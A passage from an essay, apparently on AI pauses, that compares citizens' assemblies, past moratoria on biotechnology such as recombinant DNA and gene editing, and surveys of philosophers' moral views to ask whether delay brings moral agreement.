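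The prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, commissioned a citizens' convention in the autumn of 2022. Its 184 members met for 27 days and questioned more than sixty doctors, patients, philosophers, religious representatives and others. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, 84 percent of those voting on 19 February 2023 found the existing framework inadequate, 75 percent favoured "active assistance in dying" and 19 percent opposed it. After studying the subject for more than two months, members were less favourable than the public in the Ifop polls. They may have developed doubts that a short questionnaire doesn't bring out, although the questions were also different.

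President Macron promised a bill by the end of that summer. The government did not present one until April 2024, and two months later he dissolved the National Assembly, which ended the debate. Members of parliament revived the proposals in 2025 as two bills, one on palliative care and one on assisted dying. The National Assembly passed both that May.

The Senate then rejected the bill on assisted dying three times. In January 2026 a Senate committee removed the word "right" from the bill and limited the measure to people expected to die very soon. CESE, the council that ran the convention, quoted its rapporteur that month as complaining that the Senate's version swept aside what the citizens had proposed. The National Assembly, which has the last word, adopted the bill on 15 July 2026 by 291 votes to 241, as Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition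 de loi* (2026) reports. In CESE's *Fin de vie* (2026), the council's president called the final law the result of years of demanding work.

The Constitutional Council upheld the law with reservations in August, and Macron signed it on the 18th. The health minister confirmed that it will take effect in January 2027 (Blick, *La loi française sur l'aide à mourir entrera en vigueur*, 2026). The decree setting out the procedure was still a draft on 2 December (Robillard, *Un projet de décret détaille la procédure d'aide à mourir*, 2026). If the January date holds, the law will take effect 51 months after Borne's request, and the convention sat for fewer than four of those months.

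Parliament also changed the citizens' proposal. Most members of the convention wanted to allow both assisted suicide and euthanasia, because neither alone would suit every patient. Under the law, patients must take the lethal substance themselves unless they are physically unable to, in which case a doctor or nurse may give it (see 24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026)).

The proposals on palliative care were much less controversial, and parliament passed the palliative care law almost unanimously in May 2026. But France had already promised everyone access to palliative care in a 1999 law, as Lombard (2026) points out in *Lois sur la fin de vie*. The care still fell short, despite that law and long-standing agreement on the issue. Lombard cites the national audit office's finding that, at the current pace, it would take more than a century to give every practising family doctor further training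 in palliative care.

### The Irish amendments that failed

Under the Irish constitution, the state should try to ensure that economic need does not force mothers to work to the neglect of their "duties in the home". The constitution also bases the family on marriage. In 2013 the Constitutional Convention proposed gender-inclusive language. A new citizens' assembly took up gender equality in January 2020 and made 45 recommendations in 2021. It wanted the constitution to protect families not based on marriage and oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and in the wider community.

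A parliamentary committee worked on the proposals until the end of 2022, and the government settled its own wording a year later. One amendment extended the family to "other durable relationships", a phrase ministers had trouble explaining. The other said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families. The assembly had also recommended an explicit constitutional guarantee of gender equality, which the government left out.

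The large parties backed both amendments, which led in polls in the weeks before the vote. On 8 March 2024 voters rejected the family amendment by 68 to 32 percent and the care amendment by 74 to 26. Turnout was 44 percent, compared with 60.5 percent for the marriage referendum.

Some disability campaigners and carers opposed the care amendment because it offered too little, while conservatives opposed both amendments because they changed too much. The votes therefore don't show that Irish people had turned against gender equality. In 1992, too, the government had hoped for a moderate majority, but, as Elkink and colleagues recount, liberals and hard-line conservatives together defeated its proposal on abortion, which neither side liked. An assembly's support evidently doesn't carry over to whatever text a government later writes, and broad agreement on a principle can disappear once people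 have to vote on specific wording.

### Whether assemblies cause change

Supporters believe assemblies settle moral questions sooner. They can point to the 18 months between the Citizens' Assembly's first weekend on abortion and the end of a 35-year-old constitutional ban. Voters on the losing side may also accept a result more easily if ordinary citizens examined the question first, though nobody has measured this in these cases. The narrow French vote suggests the question there is less settled.

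Sceptics reply that assemblies ratify changes in opinion that have already happened. Before each of the three successful reforms, polls had found a majority for at least the general principle. Irish voters have also changed their minds on moral questions without an assembly. They rejected divorce by almost two to one in 1986, accepted it by about 9,000 votes in 1995, and made it easier in 2019 with 82 percent in favour. Most countries that now allow same-sex marriage never held an assembly on it.

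A third view is that assemblies do little to change public opinion but get politicians to act on it. Kenny's conversion fits this view well. A commentary in Marriage Equality's *Key Findings on same-sex marriage* (2012) had called the referral to the convention "something of a time-buying exercise" and noted that the public seemed to be ahead of the politicians. If the referral was meant to buy time, it forced a decision in the end. France fits less well, since the convention persuaded the president to promise a bill but could do nothing about the dissolution or the Senate.

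Governments also decide which questions to ask and which answers to use. Before the government had replied on marriage, Carolan (2013), in *Ireland’s Constitutional Convention Considers Same-Sex Marriage*, warned that the convention might be a diversion that let politicians deflate demands for reform. The convention's full record partly supports his warning. It considered ten topics, including two it chose itself, according to the Citizens' Assembly website, but only three had led to a referendum by the end of 2018. Voters approved same-sex marriage and the removal of the offence of blasphemy. On the same day as the marriage vote, 73 percent rejected a proposal to let people run for president at 21. The government also agreed to hold a referendum on lowering the voting age to 16, then dropped the plan.

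That record is a better guide to an assembly's chances than the four cases in the table, which were chosen for their prominence. Even a fair sample of four would prove little about whether assemblies help. Suppose that 70 percent of reforms with majority support become law within four years, whether or not an assembly considers them. In a sample of four such reforms, at least three would become law about 65 percent of the time, even if the assemblies made no difference.

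A better test would compare questions that governments sent to assemblies with similar questions that they did not, using the same polls before and after. It would also need some questions on which the public was undecided or opposed. The Irish had argued about abortion since at least 1983 and the French had told pollsters their view of assisted dying since 1987, so these assemblies began work near the end of long public arguments. No government has tried to find out whether an assembly held at the start of such an argument could shorten it, as one would have to on a new question about AI or the distant future.

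## What happened during past moratoria on new technology

A moratorium can start while a technology is new and few people have a settled view of it, much earlier in the public argument than the Irish and French assemblies did. Past moratoria are therefore the closest precedents for a delay meant partly for reflection. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, examined twelve moratoria and found the earlier literature "strikingly thin".

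Moratoria serve different purposes. Some give people time to assess and control a risk they don't understand well. Others give a partial victory to people who think an activity is wrong whatever its risks. Still others stop rivals from gaining an advantage while they negotiate. A halt for moral reflection fits none of these categories neatly, because its supporters don't yet claim to know whether the activity is wrong.

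| Activity | Start of the halt | Stated purpose | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | Assess the hazards | 7 months to Asilomar, 23 to US guidelines | Work resumed under safety rules |
| Cloning a human being | March 1997 | Review the ethics | No end date | Bans in many countries |
| US-funded gain-of-function research | October 2014 | Assess risks and write a policy | 38 months | Funding resumed with extra review |
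| Gene-edited babies | 2015 | Establish safety and broad consensus | 11 years so far | Still illegal in many countries |
| Growing embryos past 14 days | Proposed 1984, British law 1990 | Permit research within a limit | Decades | Advisers in two countries now favour 28 days |

### Halts that ended with safety rules

In 1972 scientists first joined DNA from different organisms, and a year later a simpler method made this possible in most laboratories. Some feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. Some researchers thought the request unnecessary, but according to Herzog and Parson all of them complied.

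In February 1975 more than 140 scientists from 16 countries met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They sorted experiments by risk, matched each level of risk to a level of containment, and agreed that most of the work could resume. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976.

Critics are largely right that the Asilomar scientists reached agreement by leaving ethics aside. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, and The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* repeats the complaint that ethicists, philosophers and the public had no real part in the meeting. But Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts that participants did hear this objection from the law professor Alex Capron, who told them they were not competent to weigh the risks against the benefits,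 because "that is a social decision". Even with the narrow agenda, the meeting nearly ended in deadlock. On the last night lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident, which seems to have helped them agree as much as the choice of topic did.

Most of the public debate came after the scientists had lifted their halt. On the day the NIH published its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, began hearings on a planned Harvard laboratory. Two weeks later it voted for a three-month halt of its own and set up a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and the city then allowed the research under rules much like the NIH's. Among these cases, this is the best example of ordinary people using a halt to think, though they too mainly considered safety.

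By February 1978 Berg could cite more than 250 studies with no sign of harm, and the NIH soon relaxed its rules. That evidence came from experiments done after the halt, so scientists learned most about the risk by resuming work carefully. In 1977 the biologist Ethan Signer had said on television that the issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place". Nobody settled that question, and it came up again four decades later with gene editing, when Berg was among the scientists who called for another halt.

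Influenza researchers had less success with the same approach. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals, an example of *gain-of-function* research, which gives a pathogen new abilities. In January 2012, 39 researchers began a 60-day voluntary pause, partly to explain the benefits of the work to the public, and later extended it to about a year. A critic writing in Nature called the way many of them used the time "an academic exercise of self-justification". Like the Asilomar scientists, they had limited themselves to questions of safety, but outsiders did not trust them to judge whether the work was safe.

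After accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous in October 2014. Officials expected to finish their review in a year but took more than three. They commissioned an ethical analysis alongside the risk assessment. When funding resumed in December 2017, the riskiest proposals had to pass an extra review. The new policy settled who would decide, but scientists still disagreed about whether anyone should make such viruses. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous work of this kind.

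### Halts that became permanent

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell. Within ten days President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people, asked private laboratories to hold off as well, and gave a bioethics commission 90 days to report. Its members called human cloning "morally unacceptable" but struggled to agree on why, so they relied mainly on the danger to the child. They also recommended a legal ban of three to five years, after which the country would presumably reconsider the question.

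Congress never passed the ban, because scientists and drug companies feared that the bills would also stop valuable research on cloned cells. Instead, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over human cloning, and many countries and US states passed their own bans. The halt consisted of so many separate measures that the law professor Hank Greely, in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, could not recall a formal call for one, although scientific societies had pledged to hold off for five years. When the pledge expired, hardly anyone wanted to reopen the matter. Gallup found that 7 percent of Americans considered human cloning morally acceptable in 2001, and the figure was still below 20 percent two decades later. This agreement was stable, but it predated the halt. The commission's main objection was that cloning was unsafe, and its members had not agreed on another reason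 that would still apply if it became safe.

Research on human embryos shows how a short halt can become a long one without any agreement. In 1974 Congress suspended federal funding for research on living embryos and fetuses for four months while it sought advice. New rules then allowed the research if an ethics board reviewed each proposal. The board's charter expired in 1980 and nobody renewed it, so no proposal could pass. Congress later wrote this accidental ban into law, lifted it in 1993, and soon restored a version for embryos, which was still in force in 2016. In four decades the two sides did not agree on what an embryo is owed. Herzog and Parson think the dispute eased mainly because scientists found ways to make stem cells without embryos.

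How long a halt lasts depends heavily on what happens by default. Suppose legislators manage to act on a halt in only 30 percent of five-year periods. A halt that expires unless they renew it has a 3 percent chance of surviving three successive deadlines, while one that continues unless they repeal it has a 34 percent chance of lasting as long. But an expiry date doesn't guarantee that a halt will end. The limit on federal funding for embryo research expires every year, and Congress renews it each time as part of a budget it has to pass.

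### Fourteen days

The longest-running case is a limit on how long scientists may grow a human embryo in the laboratory. In 1984, a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a limit of 14 days, shortly before the *primitive streak* appears. The streak is a line of cells that marks the start of the body's layout, and once it appears, the embryo can no longer split into twins. The number was a compromise, since three committee members opposed any embryo research. Other countries copied the limit, and China's 2003 guidelines include it, as Macintosh notes in *Heritable Genome Editing and the Downsides of a Global Moratorium*.

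British politicians changed their minds in the years around the proposal. In February 1985 members of parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, but the bill later ran out of time. In April 1990 they voted 364 to 193 to allow research on embryos up to 14 days old. Scientists and patients' groups had campaigned hard between the votes. Research had also continued under voluntary supervision, and days before the 1990 vote doctors reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested for inherited disease. Politicians could therefore consider results as well as arguments, which they could not have done under a complete halt.

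For the next 25 years, the 14-day limit had almost no practical effect, because embryos died in the laboratory well before the fourteenth day. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and debate over the limit resumed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its absolute ban on growing embryos past 14 days, but asked for public discussion before anyone did so. The Dutch Health Council recommended extending the limit to 28 days in 2023, and the British regulator did the same in 2024, when the limit had been law in Britain for 34 years.

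Society had decades to think about the 14-day limit and mostly left it alone until it began to restrict research. By then, the Catholic Church and others who had opposed all embryo research in 1984 had not changed their minds, nor had those who thought early embryos had little moral status. The rule shows that people can live with a compromise for a long time without agreeing, but it gives little reason to expect that they will use extra time to reach agreement when no decision is pressing.

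### Gene-edited babies

*Heritable genome editing* means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that the resulting children pass the change on. Biologists and ethicists met in Napa, California, in January 2015 and called for a worldwide halt that spring, as *Limits of Responsibility* (Hurlbut 2015) recounts. In December the organisers of an international summit declared that using the technique to make babies would be irresponsible "unless and until" scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus". Of these halts, this one has come closest to making moral agreement a condition for going ahead.

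Experts dropped this moral condition after about 14 months, although no survey or public process had shown that societal consensus existed. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies said trials could go ahead if they met certain conditions, and societal consensus was no longer one of them. In The Hastings Center's *Why Avoid the “M-Word” in Human Genome Editing?*, the philosopher Françoise Baylis describes this as a move from "unless and until" to "provided that".

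In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. China's guidelines forbade this but set no penalties, and a court later sent him to prison under other rules. In March 2019 Baylis, Berg and 16 others proposed a five-year global halt to such editing. After that, a country could allow a particular use only if it first gave notice, discussed the use internationally and found broad consensus at home. Critics thought this would change little because more than 30 countries already prohibited such editing (Medical Xpress, 2019). Dratwa and Prainsack, in *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, asked why compliance should be voluntary and who would decide what counts as safe.

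Those five years ended in 2024 without a consensus. In May 2025 three organisations in the gene-therapy field asked for ten more. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* repeats the call and says that inclusive public dialogue has still not adequately addressed the ethical concerns. The campaigners for a halt were asking for time to hold the same discussion ten years after the first summit.

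Technology and investment moved faster. Several start-ups have explored editing embryos for pregnancy, and better tools can change DNA without cutting both strands (Undark, *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, 2026). In June 2026, scientists reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage (Tangermann, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could “Open the Floodgates”*, 2026). One of the start-ups, Origin Genomics, wants to show that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, 2026). Its founder has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal prohibition (Center for Genetics and Society, *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*).

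Ethicists are still divided over heritable gene editing. In October 2026 Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argued for standards with credible international oversight (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026)). A month later Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argued that new ways of reversing an edit undermine the traditional case for prohibition (*Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026)). More generally, the case for a delay meant to avoid an irreversible step weakens if new technology makes the step reversible, even if nobody's values have changed.

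### Whether a halt helps people think

Supporters of the 2019 proposal said a halt would allow time for debate. Landon Getz and Graham Dellaire, writing for The Hastings Center, argued that societies might never build a consensus if doctors moved quickly to clinical trials. In *A Step in the Right Direction*, the Center for Genetics and Society also hoped for unrushed and inclusive discussion, but pointed out that nearly all 18 signatories were scientists. Such discussion has happened on a small scale. In 2021 *A virtual deliberative public engagement study on heritable genome editing* set out a plan for a public discussion in South Africa because the views of ordinary people were missing, and a few other countries have held citizens' juries.

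Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, feared that a moratorium would suppress open discussion. A little evidence supports this. In a column reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a journalist said he had heard from scientists who privately favoured a more liberal approach to embryo editing, but most were "too timid to speak up publicly". Their silence may be due more to He Jiankui's imprisonment than to any moratorium.

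The legal scholar Kerry Lynn Macintosh makes the most detailed case against a halt. Macintosh (2022), in *Heritable genome editing and cognitive biases*, argues as follows:

1. People tend to think that whatever exists is good, and better still if it has existed for a long time. Psychologists call this *status quo bias*.
2. They also remember bad news longer than good news, and most of what they have heard about gene-edited babies concerns He's experiment.
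3. A legal halt becomes part of the status quo, so the same bias protects it.
4. The halt prevents the births of healthy children, which are what would change people's minds.
5. If politicians wait for far more than a simple majority before lifting it, they will wait indefinitely.

Her main example is in vitro fertilisation (IVF). She cites polls from the 1970s in which 85 percent of people wanted to ban it, and today a ban would be unthinkable. The 85 percent figure comes from a 2002 law article defending cloning. In a Gallup poll taken weeks after the first IVF birth in 1978, about 60 percent of Americans already approved. If both numbers are roughly right, opinion turned very quickly once people saw a healthy baby, which fits her argument well.

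American polls on gene editing fit Macintosh's argument less clearly. In these polls, 72 percent approved of changing an unborn baby's genes to treat a serious disease in 2018, and 66 percent in 2020. Congress had blocked trials since the 2016 budget by forbidding the FDA to accept applications. Support did not grow during the halt, as Macintosh would predict, but she suggests that He Jiankui's experiment may explain the fall. In the 2020 poll, 66 percent also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. If everyone answered both questions, at least 32 percent approved of the treatment and condemned the research, so many people's views were still unclear after five years without trials.

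Macintosh's argument also counts against her own proposal to let the FDA regulate editing for safety and effectiveness. If people approve of whatever exists, they will come to approve of gene-edited babies once there are some, whether or not making them is right. Their approval would then come from familiarity rather than reflection. Both a halt and permission would therefore bias later opinion, but a halt is easier to reverse, because legislators can lift it and the birth of a gene-edited child can't be undone.

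A test by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, whose paper Macintosh cites, can help tell bias from good judgement. If people think that both more and less of something would be bad, they should explain why the present amount is best. For a halt, they should explain why its current length or strictness is right. Their reason could be that researchers will finish a particular study in two years, but if they can only say that it feels too early to change, they may be showing the bias.

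Each side has some cases in its favor. The American restrictions on embryo research and the block on editing trials support Macintosh. House Democrats left that block out of a draft budget in 2019 because they preferred an open debate, but a committee put it back. Cambridge supports the other side, because residents used a short halt to study the question and then let the work proceed. The recombinant DNA and gain-of-function halts also ended, so status quo bias can be overcome when a halt has a specific task and officials or scientists want to finish it. Cloning is weak evidence for either side, because almost everyone opposed it throughout. The British vote of 1990 offers some support for both, because politicians debated for years while research within the limit continued.

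Requiring consensus may be the weakest part of these moratoria. Another essay from The Hastings Center argues that broad agreement on editing is unlikely because some people regard every embryo as a person. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, reject both a moratorium and binding law as impractical. They propose that scientists, clinicians and others in the field work towards an agreement and keep revising it. That might produce workable rules sooner, but it would leave much of the decision to the people who do the work, as Asilomar did.

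### How AI differs

In an interview with Distillations, the historian of science Luis Campos compares AI now with recombinant DNA in 1975, when experts disagreed and were still changing their positions. The practical circumstances are less alike. Berg's group could reach most of the relevant scientists with one letter, and nearly all of them worked in universities or publicly funded institutes. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, which should make a halt easier to agree on, but they are competitors based in several countries, and many other companies are close behind. Rival governments also want the technology for military use.

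The biotechnology halts held back little business, research or medical care. The biotech company Genentech was not founded until 1976, so no recombinant DNA industry stood to lose money in 1974. The 2014 funding pause affected about two dozen experiments. Undark cites an estimate that embryo editing could benefit fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States, those where every embryo the parents could produce would inherit a disease. A long halt to AI would cost companies and their customers far more, and would delay medical and scientific benefits for many more people. None of the five cases shows competition forcing an end to a halt, but none of those halts faced the pressure that losses on this scale would create.

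The European Union's halt on approving new genetically modified crops is a better guide to how a moratorium works when commercial stakes are high. In 1999 twelve member states said they would suspend approvals until stricter rules were in place, despite the interests of large agricultural companies and exporting countries. Approvals resumed in 2004. Herzog and Parson think the halt helped mainly by exhausting both sides until they gave up their most extreme positions. It did not settle the safety dispute, because opponents distrusted the experts and safety was only one of their objections.

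Checking compliance is also different for AI. A small laboratory can edit an embryo in secret, and the world learned of He's experiment only after the twins were born. Training a very large AI model takes a data centre full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find more easily. It would be harder for them to detect better algorithms, or a company using a model internally to help build the next one. Nuclear testing may be a closer parallel, since a few powerful states can watch one another for explosions. Herzog and Parson note that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea was still observing a test moratorium in 2016, although the treaty banning tests was not in force. Those states stopped testing without agreeing on the morality of nuclear weapons.

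## How far professional philosophers change their views

Most people living through a delay would have little time to think about moral questions. Academic philosophers think about them for a living, and part of their job is to find each other's mistakes. If time and careful argument make people's values converge, philosophers' values should converge sooner than anyone else's.

### Two surveys, eleven years apart

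In November 2009 the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers sent 30 questions to members of 99 leading departments in North America, Europe and Australasia. About 47 percent of the roughly 2,000 recipients replied, according to Chalmers's *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014). Each question offered two to four positions, and respondents could accept one, lean towards one, or give another answer, such as that the question was too unclear.

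*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports on a second survey, from October 2020. The survey had 100 questions, including the original 30, and went to 7,685 philosophers around the world, of whom 1,785 (23 percent) completed it.

To measure change, they compared two narrower groups. The *comparable departments* were 100 departments selected much as they had been in 2009. In these departments, 648 of 2,407 philosophers (27 percent) replied, many of them newcomers to the profession. The *same people* were philosophers from the 2009 target group who answered both surveys. The published percentages fit a group of 337. The survey's website, PhilPeople, also compares the original 99 departments at both dates.

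Simple changes in percentages would mislead, because the 2020 form made it easier to endorse several positions at once, and Bourget and Chalmers count such answers as "other" in the comparison. They therefore calculate a *swing*. A position's relative strength is the percentage who chose it minus the average percentage for all the positions on that question. The swing is the relative strength in 2020 minus the relative strength in 2009.

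The trolley problem shows how this works. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In 2009, 74.8 percent of the same people said one ought to switch and 6.2 percent said one ought not to. The average of the two is 40.5, so not switching had a relative strength of −34.3. In 2020 the figures were 67.4 and 10.7 percent, with an average of 39.1 and a relative strength of −28.4. The swing towards not switching was 5.9 points. In a group of 337, the number against switching rose from 21 to 36.

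### What changed

The next table includes three general theories of ethics. Consequentialists judge acts by their results. Deontologists think duties and rights limit what people may do for the sake of good results. Virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes, not beliefs that could be true or false.

| Position | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 | Swing | Comparable departments, 2009 | Comparable departments, 2020 | Swing |
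|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't switch the trolley | 6.2% | 10.7% | +5.9 | 7.6% | 11.9% | +3.1 |
| Virtue ethics | 16.0% | 18.7% | +4.4 | 18.2% | 18.2% | +1.9 |
| Non-cognitivism | 16.6% | 18.7% | +4.2 | 17.0% | 17.6% | +1.5 |
| Moral realism | 54.9% | 56.4% | +2.2 | 56.4% | 59.9% | +2.7 |
| Externalism about moral motivation | 34.7% | 32.6% | 0 | 29.8% | 33.2% | +4.4 |
| Deontology | 22.8% | 20.8% | −0.4 | 25.9% | 22.5% | −1.5 |
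| Consequentialism | 29.4% | 23.7% | −4.0 | 23.6% | 21.3% | −0.5 |

These are among the larger movements. Across all 30 questions, most swings among the same people were under 2 points, which Bourget and Chalmers think tends to confirm the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views. But a swing measures only the net change in the group, so it can be small even if many members changed their views. If 30 consequentialists became deontologists and 30 deontologists became consequentialists, the swing would be zero.

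Small swings can also arise by chance. Suppose one in ten of the 337 changed sides on a two-way question, each in a random direction. The 34 changes would mostly cancel out, but would typically leave a net movement of about six people, or 1.7 percentage points. Some of the shifts in the table may be due to chance in this way. The group moved towards both moral realism and non-cognitivism, although philosophers who accept one usually reject the other.

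Even the largest swing may have little to do with reflection, because a question added in 2020 could account for all of it. The 2009 survey had one trolley question, about switching the trolley. The 2020 survey added the *footbridge* case, in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Among respondents who would not push him, 33 percent of those who saw the footbridge question first also refused to switch, compared with 16.5 percent of those who saw it second. People who wouldn't push made up about 72 percent of those with a definite answer. If half the respondents saw the footbridge question first, the order alone would add about 6 points to the share refusing to switch. Among the same people with a definite answer, that share did rise by 6 points, from 7.7 to 13.7 percent.

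Between 2009 and 2020, externalists about moral motivation, who think a person can judge an act wrong and feel no urge to avoid it, overtook internalists in the comparable departments. Among philosophers who answered both surveys, the two camps were equal in size both times. The change seems to have come from new philosophers replacing old ones, which is also how most public opinion changes.

### Divided on theory, less divided on cases

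In the full 2020 survey, 37 percent of philosophers favoured virtue ethics, 32 percent deontology and 31 percent consequentialism. Some chose more than one theory; 25 percent chose only virtue ethics, 20 percent only deontology and 21 percent only consequentialism. The next table uses these lower figures and adds the chance that two randomly chosen philosophers disagree, excluding those who gave some other answer.

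| Question | Most common answer | Other answers | Chance of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first three months | Permissible, 82% | Impermissible, 13% | 24% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75% | Permissible, 18% | 31% |
| Human genetic engineering | Permissible, 64% | Impermissible, 19% | 36% |
| Moral realism | Accept, 62% | Reject, 26% | 42% |
| Eating animals and animal products | Both permissible, 48% | Vegetarianism, 26%; veganism, 18% | 61% |
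| General theory of ethics | Virtue ethics, 25% | Consequentialism, 21%; deontology, 20% | 66% |

With three positions, the chance that two randomly chosen philosophers disagree cannot exceed 67 percent, so philosophers are about as divided over ethical theory as they could be. Yet most of them agree about abortion and the death penalty, so people can evidently reach the same verdict from different theories.

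However, the agreement on applied questions may owe little to moral argument. Philosophers who believe in God are much less likely to think abortion permissible (a correlation of −0.65), and only 19 percent of the respondents were theists, so the near-consensus may partly reflect who becomes a philosopher. Neither abortion nor capital punishment was in the 2009 survey, so the two surveys can't show whether agreement on them has grown. Philosophers are deeply split on another applied question, eating animals. About 45 percent favour vegetarianism or veganism, as do 49 percent of specialists in normative ethics.

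### What little movement can mean

Philosophers' views may be stable because they are well founded. Someone who weighed the main arguments as a student and has met no better ones since has no reason to change their mind. But this can't fully explain why views on ethical theory are stable. If only one of the three theories is right, at most 38 percent of those who chose a single theory chose correctly, and the rest have kept a mistaken view.

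Philosophers may instead be entrenched. Someone who has defended a position in print for twenty years has a reputation to protect and replies ready for objections. If entrenchment is the main obstacle, newcomers should be freer to follow the better argument, and departments should converge as newcomers join. The shift on moral motivation partly fits this prediction, because newcomers did hold different views, but departments ended up almost evenly divided.

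It is also possible that argument can't settle these questions, in which case newcomers would be as divided as the people they replace. Ethical theory seems to fit this pattern, since the chance that two philosophers in the comparable departments favoured different theories was 66 percent in both 2009 and 2020. Support for moral realism rose slightly over the same period, from 56 to 60 percent. If that pace continued, it would reach 90 percent in about 95 years.

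Eleven years is a short time in philosophy, and these explanations can each be true of different questions. If philosophers are entrenched, a delay has to last long enough for a new generation to take over, but if argument can't settle the questions, no delay, however long, will produce agreement.

### Whether training improves moral judgement

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it, though they disagreed about what this expertise consists of.

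Experiments give less reason for confidence. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested for *order effects*, where people's judgment of a case depends on which case they saw before it. They asked philosophers to rate pushing one person to save five and switching a runaway boxcar to save five. Of the philosophers who saw the push first, 73 percent rated the two acts equally, compared with 54 percent of those who saw the switch first.

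The order of the questions also seemed to affect which principles they endorsed. The doctrine of double effect is often taken to imply that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Of those who saw the push first, 46 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62 percent of the others. The philosophers appeared to choose a principle to fit judgements that the order had influenced.

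Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested whether careful thought reduces the effect of the order in which cases are presented. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. These people took about twice as long as the others, but the order affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion no less. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 percent rated the two acts equally when the switch case came first and 56 percent when it came second.

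The study also tested the effect of wording while keeping the odds the same. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200, while another has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the description said how many would "die", compared with 32 percent when it said how many would "be saved". The other academics shifted slightly less, from 83 to 43 percent.

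Defenders of philosophical expertise have several replies. The philosopher Regina Rini argued that experts who already have a view of the trolley problem should remember it, so those who wavered may never have formed one. Their wavering does little damage if they don't base theories on these cases. Other critics noted that order also affects what people see and hear, which doesn't make sight or hearing worthless. The later study also did not reproduce the most worrying result of 2012, that the order of the cases affected whether philosophers endorsed double effect. In that study, 59 percent endorsed it when the switch case came first and 62 percent when it came second.

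Answers to trolley cases may also be unusually easy to shift. Bourget and Chalmers tested every pair of questions in their 2020 survey for order effects, making 9,900 comparisons. Only two passed a threshold that one would be expected to pass by chance, and one of these was the effect of seeing the footbridge case first on answers to the trolley problem. Ordinary philosophical opinions seem much steadier than the experiments suggest.

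Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found that ethicists were slightly better than laypeople at resisting the influence of wording. They gave both groups five scenarios, including one in which a man on a pier can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. In the shark scenario, laypeople's answers depended significantly on whether the question mentioned saving the five or killing the fisherman, and ethicists' answers did not. But across the five scenarios, wording influenced both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Wiegmann acknowledged in the discussion below the article that the shark result would not remain significant after a correction for testing several effects, though he expected other researchers to replicate it.

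None of these experiments tests the kind of reflection a delay would allow. Participants spent a minute or two thinking alone about cases with no agreed answer. Philosophers may still be better at evaluating arguments and evidence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which philosophy graduate students did this much more skilfully than several other groups, including schoolteachers. That skill would help a society see what follows from its values and which of them conflict, but it would help less in choosing between values when two consistent positions rest on different intuitions.

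### The dispute over progress

In his 2014 article, Chalmers grants that philosophy makes progress but argues that there has been no "large collective convergence to the truth" on its big questions. By "large" he means as much convergence as in mathematics and the natural sciences. In the 2009 survey, only one view, that an external world exists and we can know about it, had more than 80 percent support. On 23 of the 30 questions, the leading view had less than 60 percent.

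A single survey measures disagreement at one moment, and nobody polled philosophers in 1809 or 1909, so Chalmers compares two old lists of problems. By the time he wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set them in 1900 and partly solved another seven. Philosophers had not reached general agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. The comparison is rough, since Hilbert was choosing problems for mathematicians to solve and Russell was writing an introduction for beginners, but the contrast is too large to come only from how the problems were selected.

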